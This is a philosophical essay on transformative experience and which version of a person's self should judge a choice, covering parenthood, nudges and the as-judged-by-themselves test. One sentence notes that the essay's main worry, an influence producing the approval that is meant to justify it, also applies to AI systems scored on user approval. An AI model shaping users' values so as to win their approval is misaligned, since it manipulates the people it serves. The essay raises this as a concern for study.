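# Transformative Experience and Whose Reflective Endorsement Should Count

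## How a person's values can change, and which versions of the person can be asked

People's values change over their lives. Parenthood, illness, education or growing older can make someone want things they never wanted before, and they may then disagree with their earlier self about whether a choice was good. Philosophers, economists and, more recently, computer scientists have asked which self's view should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

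Carroll and colleagues raise this as a problem for the design of AI systems, but a friend who had promised to keep Alice off fast food would be in the same spot. Much depends on what has happened to Alice in the meantime, and her second request does not reveal it. Perhaps a doctor has told her that her diet was never the cause of her trouble. Perhaps she has found out what three months of steamed vegetables are like. Or perhaps she cares less about her health than she used to. (She may also just be hungry, in which case her values haven't changed at all.)

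### Facts, experiences and ends

The doctor's news would be a case of learning a fact. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) illustrates this kind of change with two lottery tickets. Someone who may pick either ticket is indifferent between them until they learn that the left one has won, and then they very much want it. They always wanted a winning ticket and have only found out which one it is. Their preference for the left ticket is "derived" because it follows from another preference together with a belief. A preference is "fundamental" when no other preference justifies it, even with the relevant beliefs added. A person's ends are the things they want in this fundamental way.

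A person can learn what something is like without changing what they value. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others cannot stand. Someone who has only heard that it smells like dead rats does not know how it tastes or whether they will like it. They find out when they take the first bite. They may then want durian every week, but they can still be looking for the same things in food as before.

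A person's ends can also change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The news changes what the person wants for its own sake. It doesn't bear on parties the way a winning number bears on a ticket. So checking whether the person learned something doesn't show which kind of change took place.

Some economists have denied that ends ever change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone. On their model, a heroin addict has wanted a commodity called "euphoria" all along; using the drug makes euphoria harder to produce later, so the addict uses more. Likewise, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and later threw them out wanted social distinction throughout. If this is right, Alice changes her mind only because of new information or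 new circumstances.

Strohmaier and Messerli have two replies. The first is that preferences are mental states, which exist in brains, and heroin interferes with brains, so it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference intact. They expect the same of brain damage, pregnancy and growing up. The second is that Stigler and Becker keep tastes stable only by adding hidden commodities and special assumptions about the demand for them, which may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The first reply seems stronger. A clever enough modeller can probably redescribe any change in preferences as new information about some deeper want, but it doesn't follow that the person ever had that want.

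Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, helps to show why the kind of change matters. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much one wants it) by its probability and adding up the results. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20, a wasted application is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. With a 40 per cent chance of admission, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so the student should apply. The rule does not explain where the 20 came from. Friedman (2015) points out in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* that decision theorists do not typically ask how people came by their preferences.

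Suppose the student learns that the chance of admission is only 20 per cent. The sum falls to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, and the student should not apply, though their ends haven't changed. Or suppose the student has no idea what university life is like and can't tell whether a place deserves 20 or something nearer 5. A term there would settle the number by standards the student already has. But suppose the student falls in love with carpentry and comes to regard a university place as a burden worth −5.

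The student could be asked "What would you want if you knew more?" both before and after this last change, and each time be given full knowledge of what studying at the university and building furniture are like, along with the fact that the university will certainly say yes. The student would apply with the old ends, because 20 is more than 0, but not with the new ones, because −5 is less than 0. Both versions have all the facts and have done the arithmetic correctly. When a person lacks only facts or experience, the question has one answer, however hard it may be to find, because there is only one set of ends to combine with the new knowledge. If the person's ends have changed, the answer can depend on which set is used, so somebody has to specify which version of the person "you" refers to.

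If there are facts about which ends are worth having, one could object that the list of facts left them out, and that a student who knew them too might give up the university or the workshop. But then we could use those facts directly, and would have little reason to ask what the student would want. Information can also change a person's ends, as the letter did, so informing someone and waiting to see what they want doesn't always show what a person with their original ends would want if informed.

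The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced two terms for such changes in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An epistemically transformative experience, such as tasting durian for the first time, teaches a person what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or point of view. Some experiences do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives parenthood as Paul's paradigm case, which she uses to challenge ordinary accounts of rational choice. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding Transformative Experience*, argue that the change often builds up over long periods, and that people are open to it because they are vulnerable, dependent on others and prone to affliction.

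An adaptive preference is one that a person has because their options are narrow. This differs from being realistic about those options. With a one-in-ten chance of admission, applying is worth −7 to the student. If the student doesn't apply for that reason but still values a place at 20, only their plans have adapted. If they come to see a place as worthless because it is out of reach, their preference has adapted too.

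### Four versions of one person

Conflicts over such changes can involve four versions of a person. The present self is the person when they make the choice, with the values they hold then. The earlier and later selves are the person before and after a change in values. The idealized self is the person as they would be with full information, sound reasoning and time to reflect. Which self counts as present, earlier or later depends on the choice in question. When Alice sets her rule, the Alice who wants to be healthy is the present self. If her values have changed by the time she asks for fast food, the health-minded Alice is then the earlier self.

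The choice belongs to the present self, who makes it and will have to answer for it, and anyone who overrules them takes that choice away. The later self has a claim too, because they have to live with the result, and that claim is strong when the result lasts forty years. But it is weaker than it seems when the choice itself produces the later self's values, because each of several incompatible options might produce a person who approves of it.

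People rarely consider their past preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and nobody thinks that a fifty-year-old tax accountant must retrain as a firefighter to fulfil a wish from age six. But sometimes the earlier self foresaw the change and opposed it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, fears that he may then lose his ideals, and tells his wife to regard their loss as the end of him. Alice's rule is a milder example, since she made it for the sort of moment when she would want to be rid of it.

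Ideal-adviser theories of well-being identify a person's good with what an idealized version of that person, who has the best information and makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want for the actual person. Nobody can ask an idealized self anything, so somebody has to work out what it would want and decide whose ends to start from. For example, the idealized Alice could be someone who values her health or someone who values her lunch.

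"Self" here means a stage in one person's life or, in the case of the idealized self, an improved version of such a stage. The young Russian talks as if wealth would put another man in his place, and philosophers disagree about whether a great enough change in values could do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Rebecca Chan with one way to avoid the dispute, which is to distinguish being the same person from having the same "practical" identity, meaning one's core preferences, life goals and ways of getting about in the world. Someone can lose their practical identity and still be the same person. One can describe a conflict between two stages of a life without first choosing a theory of what makes them stages of the same life.

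### Endorsement, and where it comes from

Even asking the present self is complicated, because people often want things they would rather not want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) separates first-order desires, such as wanting a burger, from second-order desires, such as wanting to have that desire or to be free of it. A second-order volition is the more specific wish that a certain desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug, in order to understand them better, but has no wish to take it. The physician has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act.

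Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

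If Alice craves a burger but wishes the craving would not move her, an assistant that refuses her request helps her act on the desire she wants to have. If she has come to endorse eating burgers, her second request has the same support her rule once had. Endorsement can single out one of the desires a person has at a given time, but it cannot decide between two stages of her life when she endorses different desires at each.

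Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubted that second-order volitions manage even the easier task. A second-order volition is just another desire, and he saw no reason why a person should side with it. Someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires too, and adding a third order only raises the same question again. Frankfurt had anticipated this and held that a decisive commitment ends the series, because a person who identifies with a desire without reservation has decided that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary. He looked instead to a person's values, the ends and principles they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good life. He also noticed that some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last. That suggests a rough test for Alice. If she still thinks fast food is a fine idea after she has eaten, she has probably changed her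 mind.

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives reflection a larger role. A person notices an impulse to act, steps back, and asks whether it is really a reason to act. The strength of the impulse doesn't settle this. For Korsgaard, a desire is a reason if it withstands this scrutiny, and "reason" is a word for "a kind of reflective success". Whether a desire withstands it depends on the person's practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their life worth living, such as being someone's friend or an adherent of a religion. People often act on impulse against their own conclusions, but they punish themselves for it with guilt and regret. Korsgaard takes this to show that the acting self concedes to the thinking self a right to govern.

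Frankfurt allowed that second-order volitions may be capricious and formed without serious thought. Reflective endorsement requires more, because it is the approval a person gives to a desire, a choice or an influence after thinking it over. Nagel's *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), a reply to Korsgaard, asks why the reflecting self has to grant or withhold approval at all. People observe many things about themselves, such as their mortality, that leave them nothing to decide. Nagel's question seems to apply better to traits and feelings than to actions, since Alice will either order the food or not.

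A harder problem is that the thinking self varies with its social world, as Korsgaard grants. People who thought of themselves as souls before God recoiled from sin, while people who lived by their reputation recoiled from dishonour. Korsgaard limits the relativism by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons needs some practical identity, and must therefore value the humanity that gives them this need. Even if she is right, the earlier and later versions of a person would share that value but could still disagree about work, faith or food. She explicitly postpones the question of how to negotiate among a person's obligations.

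Other people may also have shaped a person's values. Frankfurt imagines in a footnote that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and concludes that both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. If the person who addicted him had also thoroughly taught him to be delighted about it, he would endorse his craving however long he thought it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) states the general worry that manipulation and oppression can taint people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves. Philosophers including John Christman and Alfred Mele have responded by adding the condition that endorsement carries authority only if the person came to it by a suitable process.

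Much then depends on what "suitable" means. Everyone's standards come from some mixture of parents, teachers and luck, so having a history cannot by itself disqualify them. People also cannot step outside all their standards at once to check them. As Watson argues, a person can disown some ends only from the standpoint of other ends they keep, and those have a history too.

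## Deciding whether to become a parent

Having a first child often changes what people care about, but they have to decide whether to have one using the values they already hold. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that the usual way of making this choice is not rational, whichever option people pick. She describes a couple who have no children and are physically, financially and personally able to have one. They try to imagine life with and without a child, compare the two, and decide. Guides for prospective parents recommend much the same, and suggest that readers imagine themselves in five and ten years' time.

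### Paul's argument

The couple want to know what being parents would be like for them. Paul calls the value of living through an outcome its subjective value, to distinguish it from other considerations, such as the outcome's effect on the environment. To compare outcomes rationally, the couple need at least a rough value for each. Paul allows for much approximation, since real people cannot calculate like ideal ones, but even a rough value has to rest on evidence.

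She then borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, which she had not learned from science. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand how she would feel about it. Red might delight or terrify her, and even if she knew it would be frightening, she wouldn't know how frightening. So before she leaves the room, she has no basis for putting a value on seeing red.

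According to Paul, someone without children is in Mary's position. Carrying a child, giving birth, and seeing and touching one's own newborn are unlike any earlier experience, and both parents go through hormonal changes that babysitting does not cause. The couple therefore cannot know the value of being parents, even approximately. They might guess it correctly, but they would have no basis for the guess.

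Paul argues that prospective parents can't leave out the unknown value of being a parent and decide on the things they do know, such as what a child costs, because being a parent might turn out to be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. The usual rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. Under maximin, for example, one picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. This works without probabilities, but one still has to know how bad the worst outcomes are. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use the rule because they have eaten bad seafood before, but someone deciding whether to try Vegemite can't use it if they have never tasted anything like it.

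This conclusion applies only to people who choose on the basis of what having a child would be like. People who needed an heir or more hands on the farm could rationally choose to have children, because they were choosing for other reasons. But Paul draws a consequence she calls disturbing. If someone wants a child because of how they imagine parenthood would feel, and then cannot have one, their grief is not rational, although she does not think it wrong or blameworthy. That seems like a good reason to examine the premises closely.

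Paul also raises a problem that would remain even if the couple could foresee everything. On the Oxford University Press blog, she asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and love it. As with Mary, nobody can know what the experience is like before having it. But becoming a vampire also changes what a person cares about, so the vampire will assess the decision differently from the human who made it. Paul asks which assessment should count.

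Either problem can occur without the other. As with durian, people cannot know what Vegemite tastes like until they try it, but trying it does not change most people's values. A former smoker who is thinking of starting again knows what smoking is like, and also knows that if they do, in a month they will want cigarettes more than they do now. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, resists separating the two problems for choices like parenthood, because discovering what the experience is like is what changes the person. She may be right about the cause, but one cause can produce two problems, and solving one might not help with the other.

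### Can a childless person know enough?

Many philosophers doubt that prospective parents know as little as Mary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have looked after a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. For Krishnamurthy, babysitting, or even raising a cat, is similar enough to parenting to teach something about it. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough to make the ordinary way of deciding rational. For instance, new parents are typically short of money and sleep, and many childless people, such as philosophy graduate students, know what that is like.

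Paul replies that experience with other people's children can teach someone how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise a child of their own. She tells Harman that a person with close enough experience may already know what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent will not be epistemically transformative for them. This reply protects the definition but narrows the argument to people whose earlier lives have not taught them what parenthood is like, and Paul has not shown that most prospective parents are among them.

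Paul seems to concede more in the afterword to her 2014 book. According to Krister Bykvist's 2015 review, she comes to think that only some features of an experience matter to its value. A prospective parent might then need to know only what exhaustion, strong attachment and devotion to someone vulnerable are like. Mary has nothing comparable to start from, since no shade of grey is even slightly like red. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make a similar point in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). Resemblances give people partial knowledge of a new experience, which is often enough for a rational credence (a degree of belief) about how desirable they would find it. They also argue that it would be sensible to look inside a mystery box if everyone who did so had a good experience that they could not describe.

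Others put more trust in the imagination. Amy Kind argues that parenthood is harder to imagine than an evening's babysitting, but only by degree, so someone with a good imagination could work up from one to the other. Paul doubts that this would help much. She imagines telling a veteran that one knows what it was like to fight in Vietnam because one has seen a graphic film about the war. The veteran would be right to object to a claim of full knowledge, but a prospective parent can manage with much less. A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), reported in Daniel Villiger's 2024 survey, also found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. People could be bad at both, but the finding counts against treating transformative choices as a special case.

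If people can't imagine what having children would be like, they can consult those who have had them. Paul considers setting aside one's own projections and relying on data instead. She found that the research gave little support to the common belief that children make people happier. Parents with children at home had lower life satisfaction on average by many measures, and Evenson and Simon found no group of parents who reported higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, reports more mixed findings. In a study of 22 countries, parents were happier than childless couples in Norway and Hungary but less happy in Australia and Britain, and the United States had the largest drop. Parents also report more meaning in their lives than non-parents do.

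Paul imagines a woman named Sally who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because of such statistics. Paul finds this bizarre. Bloom's essay is a dialogue between a man and a vampire who offers to turn him into one, and the vampire has the better argument on this point. If hundreds of reviewers called a beach resort the worst experience of their lives, Sally would be foolish to dismiss their reviews because they are other people. She would be equally foolish to refuse antibiotics because nobody had tested them on her. Bykvist adds that it matters why Sally wants a child. If she wants one because she expects it to make her happy, evidence that it won't is exactly what she needs. She would give up control of her future if she had no view of her own and simply did what a social scientist told her, but that goes far beyond using evidence.

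Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, turns the use of evidence into a method. Decision theorists already know how to deal with uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin will land heads. Pettigrew treats a person's own utility as one more uncertain fact. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the utility functions the person might have, each of them a full specification of how much they would value every outcome. Pettigrew divides each state of the world S into finer states, in each of which S holds and the person has a particular function uᵢ. The utility of doing A in that finer state is then

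u(A and S and "my utility function is uᵢ") = uᵢ(A and S).

The person does not know which function is theirs, but they can give each one a probability and calculate as usual.

Pettigrew's example is a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 per cent a low one. Suppose that "high" means 20, "low" means −10, and staying childless is worth 5. For someone who resembles the respondents and has no other evidence, having a child has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11, so they should have one. If only 40 per cent had given the high answer, the sum would be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, and they should not. At no point do they have to imagine what parenthood is like. (They do have to assume that other people's numbers mean roughly what their own would mean, which is a big assumption.)

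Paul objects that choosing on the basis of a survey would not be authentic, because none of the evidence comes from the chooser's own point of view. Pettigrew imagines the chooser then learning that everyone in the survey had drastically different utilities from theirs in every other area of life. The chooser would stop relying on the survey, but someone who merely wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop. This seems to show that people can use others' reports to learn about themselves, which is not inauthentic.

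Sarah Moss has a subtler argument on Paul's side, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is 50 per cent, since she may belong to the group with the lower figure. With parenthood, it is often unclear which traits define the relevant groups, so even good data may not give people knowledge of their own chances. But calculating expected utility requires only credences that fit the evidence, which can fall well short of knowledge, and patients routinely choose treatments using such credences.

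Paul has since softened her position. She grants in the *Reply* that expert advice "solves the value gap problem" in one sense. Villiger notes that she also allows a person to refuse heroin both rationally and authentically without simulating what it would be like, because the evidence about the drug is so clear. She still denies that advice can teach anyone what the life they are choosing is like. A man blind from birth may learn from others that green will be his favourite colour and still not know what seeing green is like. Paul thinks this matters because big choices involve sacrifices, such as a slower career, and people want to understand why the sacrifices are worth making. Without that understanding they do lose something, but they can still choose rationally.

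### When the child changes the parent's values

Pettigrew states that treating utility as uncertain does not settle whose utility to use. In his example, someone deciding whether to adopt currently values time with friends above time with family. Adopting would give them much more time with family and much less with friends, and it would also reverse their priorities. Suppose they now rate childless life at 10 and life as a parent at 4, would swap those ratings as a parent, and know all this in advance. Their present ratings favor staying childless, while the ratings they would have as a parent favor adopting. More research won't help, because they already know all the ratings. Somebody has to decide how much each stage of the person's life should count, as Pettigrew does when he combines the stages into a weighted sum.

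Pettigrew notes that a person's second-order desires (what they want to want, in Frankfurt's sense) may also change, so these desires may not break the tie. A person who is now content to be someone who puts friends first would, as a parent, be content to be someone who puts family first.

The same difficulty affects what parents' testimony can establish, because the people who answer a survey about parenthood already have parents' values. Paul illustrates the worry with frontal lobotomies. People who have had one seem very content afterwards, she says, but this is obviously no reason to have one. The comparison is unfair to parents in one respect, because a lobotomy damages a person's ability to judge how things have gone, while parents can still reflect and conclude that becoming a parent was a mistake. Paul (2019) herself says in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* that the trade-off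 between joy and difficulty turns out not to suit some people. Parents' contentment is therefore better evidence than that of lobotomy patients, but it is still evidence about how things look after the change, and someone who has not changed can ask why that view should govern them.

A study that Bloom describes has the same limitation. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who were torn over an important decision to flip a virtual coin on a website, and recorded more than 20,000 flips. People who got heads, which meant making the change, were more likely to do so and later reported being happier than those who got tails. Bloom's narrator concludes that undecided people should say yes. That follows if later happiness is the right measure, but a person who doubts whether their changed self should be the judge will not accept that measure.

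Bloom also suggests that the answer depends on the kind of value that changes. Someone who dislikes jazz has no good reason to refuse a course that would make them love it, since they would then have more to enjoy. But someone who thinks it wrong to treat people as food has good reason to refuse a change that would make them think it fine. So the later self's judgment might count for tastes, and the present self's for morals. Parenthood doesn't fit clearly into either category, because new parents may care less about their work and friends, and far more about their child than about anyone else. Prospective parents who long for this change may see it as more like learning to love jazz, while those who dread it may see it as more like losing a principle.

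### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that prospective parents, who cannot know what parenthood is like, can instead ask whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. She calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. McQueen illustrates it in *Choosing to be changed* with Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is considering working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia cannot tell what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she may know that she values new experiences and wants to find out how they would change her. If so, on Paul's account it is rational for her to go, whether the experience turns out good or bad.

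This leaves the decision to the present self. The later self may well approve of the result, but that approval does not settle the question. Paul uses this to defend people who choose not to become parents. Even if they would have been happier as parents, they may prefer to remain who they are, and it would be patronising to say that they have failed to see what they really want. This seems to be the most attractive part of her view, because it explains how "you'd love it once you had one" can be true without being a decisive reason.

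The wish to discover something is a weak basis for the choice, though. Villiger sets out a dilemma that several critics have raised. If discovery is valuable because of what it is like to make the discovery, then its value is as unknown as the value of parenthood. If it is valuable for some other reason, such as broadening a person's experience, then the unknown value of being a parent might swamp it, as Paul said it might swamp everything else. Paul would have to explain why discovery is exempt, and Villiger finds no explanation so far. Bykvist adds that many people, himself included, do not care about such discoveries. It would be odd to call them irrational for that.

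People also cannot rank two unknown lives by appealing to a wish to discover. Someone torn between having a child and emigrating alone to a country with a very different culture will discover a great deal either way. Paul says such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but she does not say what would make one discovery worth more. If they choose the child because they like looking after people, that preference has settled the matter, and the appeal to discovery adds nothing. The difficulty may even arise in her central case. Paul herself observes that staying childless has dramatic effects too. A thirty-year-old without children knows what being childless is like at thirty, but not what it will be like at sixty.

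The choice also affects the child. McQueen imagines asking an expectant mother why she became pregnant and hearing that she wanted to discover what it would be like to be a parent. Most of us would hope for something more, such as that she wanted to love and care for someone and was in a position to do it. Likewise, a partner who asks "Why did you marry me?" would not be happy to hear "To find out what it would be like." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could reply that one could make the same moral complaint about any choice based on self-interest. Paul also accepts that moral values matter in such decisions, but holds that they rarely settle them. On that reading, people may choose for the sake of discovery among the options their duties permit. McQueen would still give discovery little weight and use it mainly to break ties.

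### Leaping, aspiring and acting in character

Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices in *Big Decisions* (2006), eight years before Paul's book. She describes big decisions as irreversible choices that transform a person's core beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks there is no rational way to make them, because people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". In earlier work with Sidney Morgenbesser, she had compared some major life decisions to picking one of several identical cans of soup from a shelf, with no reason to prefer any particular can.

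A choice can be agonising even if a person's values fail to settle it, so the agony of deciding whether to become a parent does not show that the comparison with picking a can of soup is wrong. Paul discusses a suggestion by John McCoy and Tomer Ullman that the agony comes from having to rule out possible selves for good without being able to see what their lives would have been like. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, neither the present nor the later self has special authority over the outcome, and the present self decides because nobody else is there to do it.

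Her practical advice is to act reasonably when one cannot act rationally, by taking a smaller step that can be reversed. A couple who are unsure about marriage can live together first, which gives their later selves some say because they can still reverse the decision. Parenthood allows this less than almost any other choice, since a couple can look after nieces and nephews for a weekend but cannot have a child provisionally.

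Agnes Callard denies that becoming a parent has to be such a leap. Her book *Aspiration* (2018), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, discusses people trying to acquire values they do not yet have. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but acts on a dim sense that there is something to appreciate. Callard uses the word "proleptic" for such provisional reasons, which rest on a vague and indirect grasp of the good a person is aiming at. People who have children have often spent years thinking about it and learning what they can, so the decision is one step in a much longer change.

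For Callard, the present self chooses, but it treats the values it hopes to acquire as a better guide than the ones it has. This solves a problem that Paul's appeal to discovery could not, because an aspiring parent wants the particular good of raising a child, not just to find something out. The account fits people who long for a child better than it fits people who are torn or are going along with a partner's longing. Aspirations can also be misguided. In Bloom's dialogue, many mortals beg to become vampires, but their longing doesn't make it any better to drink people's blood. So the later self's authority must depend partly on whether its values are worth having, and not only on someone having aspired to them.

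Ruth Chang gives the decisive role to the will. Chang (2015) focuses on choices that transform a person in the making, rather than choices that lead to a transforming experience later. Suppose that all the reasons for and against having a child leave the question open. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person can then put their will behind one side, which strengthens the reasons on that side and makes them someone for whom that choice is rational. Authority stays with the present self, who does not have to predict what the later self will think. Whether people can add to their reasons just by willing is disputed, and it may be unclear whose will should count when a couple cannot agree.

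McQueen sides most openly with the present self, and recommends that people decide from the values, roles and commitments that make up their practical identity. Someone who gives up a football match to comfort a bereaved friend goes because that is what a good friend does, not because they have compared what the two evenings would be like. Julia can decide to go to Syria because she is a doctor who cares about people in need, whatever it is like there. In the same way, a person who values family life and caring for others has reasons to have a child, and a person who values solitude, travel and sleeping late has reasons not to. Many people value all of these things. If their values support both options equally well, McQueen would let them use a taste for new experiences to decide.

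One objection is that parenthood may change the identity on which the person based the choice. McQueen asks why this should matter to someone who wants to act with integrity now, since they cannot control or predict the change. Such a person still plans for a future self, but one who develops out of the present self and carries its projects further.

This answer works best for changes that nobody could have foreseen. The person in Pettigrew's adoption case can foresee theirs, and surveys of parents may make some of these changes fairly predictable. Pettigrew thinks that person is making a mistake if they turn down a child only because they put friends first today, and he calls this a kind of chauvinism about one's current values. The opposite case is harder on the child. McQueen grants that a person who has always enjoyed the company of friends' children may not value being a parent once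 they become one. That person will have acted with complete integrity but will still have to bring up the child with the values they have by then.

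## Being steered towards adopting a child

When people decide whether to have children, others usually take an interest, such as parents hoping for grandchildren or a government that wants more taxpayers. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein described a mild way to influence people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option or making it much harder to choose. Customers in a cafeteria tend to pick whatever they see first, so a manager who lists the salads at the top of the menu nudges them towards salad, though they can still order chips. A nudge towards parenthood would leave people just as free to choose, but if it worked, it would also change the values they use to judge the nudge.

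### The as-judged-by-themselves test

Thaler and Sunstein aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which corrects the route but lets the driver choose the destination. In one of his examples, Edna, a professor, thinks that joining her university's retirement plan would be a terrific idea but never gets round to it. When the university starts to enrol its staff automatically, she stays in the plan and is very glad. In another, Ted wishes he had never started smoking and finally quits because he cannot bear the pictures of sick people on the packets. Both wanted the result before the nudge and still want it afterwards, so it doesn't matter whether we ask them before or after.

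Under the test in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), a nudge is legitimate if the chooser would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions. They would have all the time they need to think about it, all the relevant evidence and unlimited computing power. They would also make no mistakes in logic or statistics and feel no pull from temptation or inertia. Nobody can create these conditions, so the nudger has to work out what the chooser would say. In effect, the test gives authority to an idealized version of the later self rather than to whatever people actually say.

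Some people would rather make their own mistakes than do well because somebody manipulated a menu. If we asked them only whether they were glad of their choice, they might still say yes. Pettigrew would therefore ask whether they are glad that somebody nudged them into it, so that people who object to nudges can say no.

It is also unclear how much to idealize. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and the government nudges them to pay £200. The extra £60 would do them more good in retirement, when they will be poorer, but they care so little about the distant future that they would rather have the money now. Their idealized self will welcome the nudge if this lack of concern is a bias, which idealizing should remove, but may not welcome it if it is a preference, which idealizing should preserve. Theorists of rationality disagree about which it is. Pettigrew would nearly always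 use the chooser's own account of rationality, except where it rests on bad evidence, such as the word of a fake expert.

### Glad of it afterwards

Pettigrew's main example, Happy Parent, resembles his adoption case, except that the government intervenes. Someone prefers to stay childless but knows that this preference would probably reverse if they adopted. The government nudges them to adopt, they do, and they come to love the child so much that they would not go back for anything. When we ask whether they are glad of the nudge, they say "Of course I am!"

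So the nudge passes the test, but Pettigrew thinks it shouldn't. The government has pushed someone towards an end they did not have, knowing that the push would give them that end. The nudge produced the approval that is supposed to justify it. The same worry applies to AI systems scored on their users' approval. Idealizing the later self does not help, because the parent approves out of love for their child, not because they are misinformed, tempted or bad at statistics.

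A nudge in the other direction would pass too. If the government had encouraged the same person to stay childless, they would have kept their present values and been content. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test is indeterminate for transformative choices like this one, because people might be happy either way. Sunstein had already found the same problem in a more ordinary choice, in which Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If it had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. If she had no preference beforehand, nobody can use her approval to decide which plan to give her.

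Paul and Sunstein suggest that we might settle such cases by asking directly which outcome is better for the person's welfare, though they acknowledge that the goods at stake, which for parents would include happiness and meaning, may be hard to compare. Sunstein also suggests finding out what informed people choose when nobody nudges them. That could work for health plans, but people who choose to adopt without encouragement have often wanted a child for years, so their choices are weak evidence of what is good for someone who doesn't want one.

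Sunstein replies that the test still rules out some nudges. If an employer rearranges its cafeteria to promote salad and a customer turns out to hate salad, the nudge fails the test. Likewise, a nudge towards adoption would fail for anyone who would later regret adopting. This gives people some protection, but least when the influence is most thorough. Sunstein himself mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

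### Why being glad is not enough

People reason in much the same way about their own choices. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible. Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that motherhood would be easier later and that having a child now would harm her education. She also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. If she therefore concludes that she should conceive now, her reasoning has gone wrong.

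Harman sets aside the easy cases, in which the later gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. Nobody should take a drug because it will make them glad about their terrible decisions. But a mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists. For the remaining cases, Harman formulates a principle that might justify the reasoning, called Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and will then be in no worse a position to judge. A similar principle applies to beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with more evidence, you will reasonably think it likely to rain on Saturday, you might as well think so today.

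Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a starker version of the girl's case. Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting would remove this risk, and she much prefers to wait. But if she conceived now, she would come to love that child and would not want to exchange them for the healthier child she could have had instead, who would have been a different person. So she would be glad she hadn't waited, but this seems a terrible reason to conceive now. A nudge to do so would still pass the as-judged-by-themselves test.

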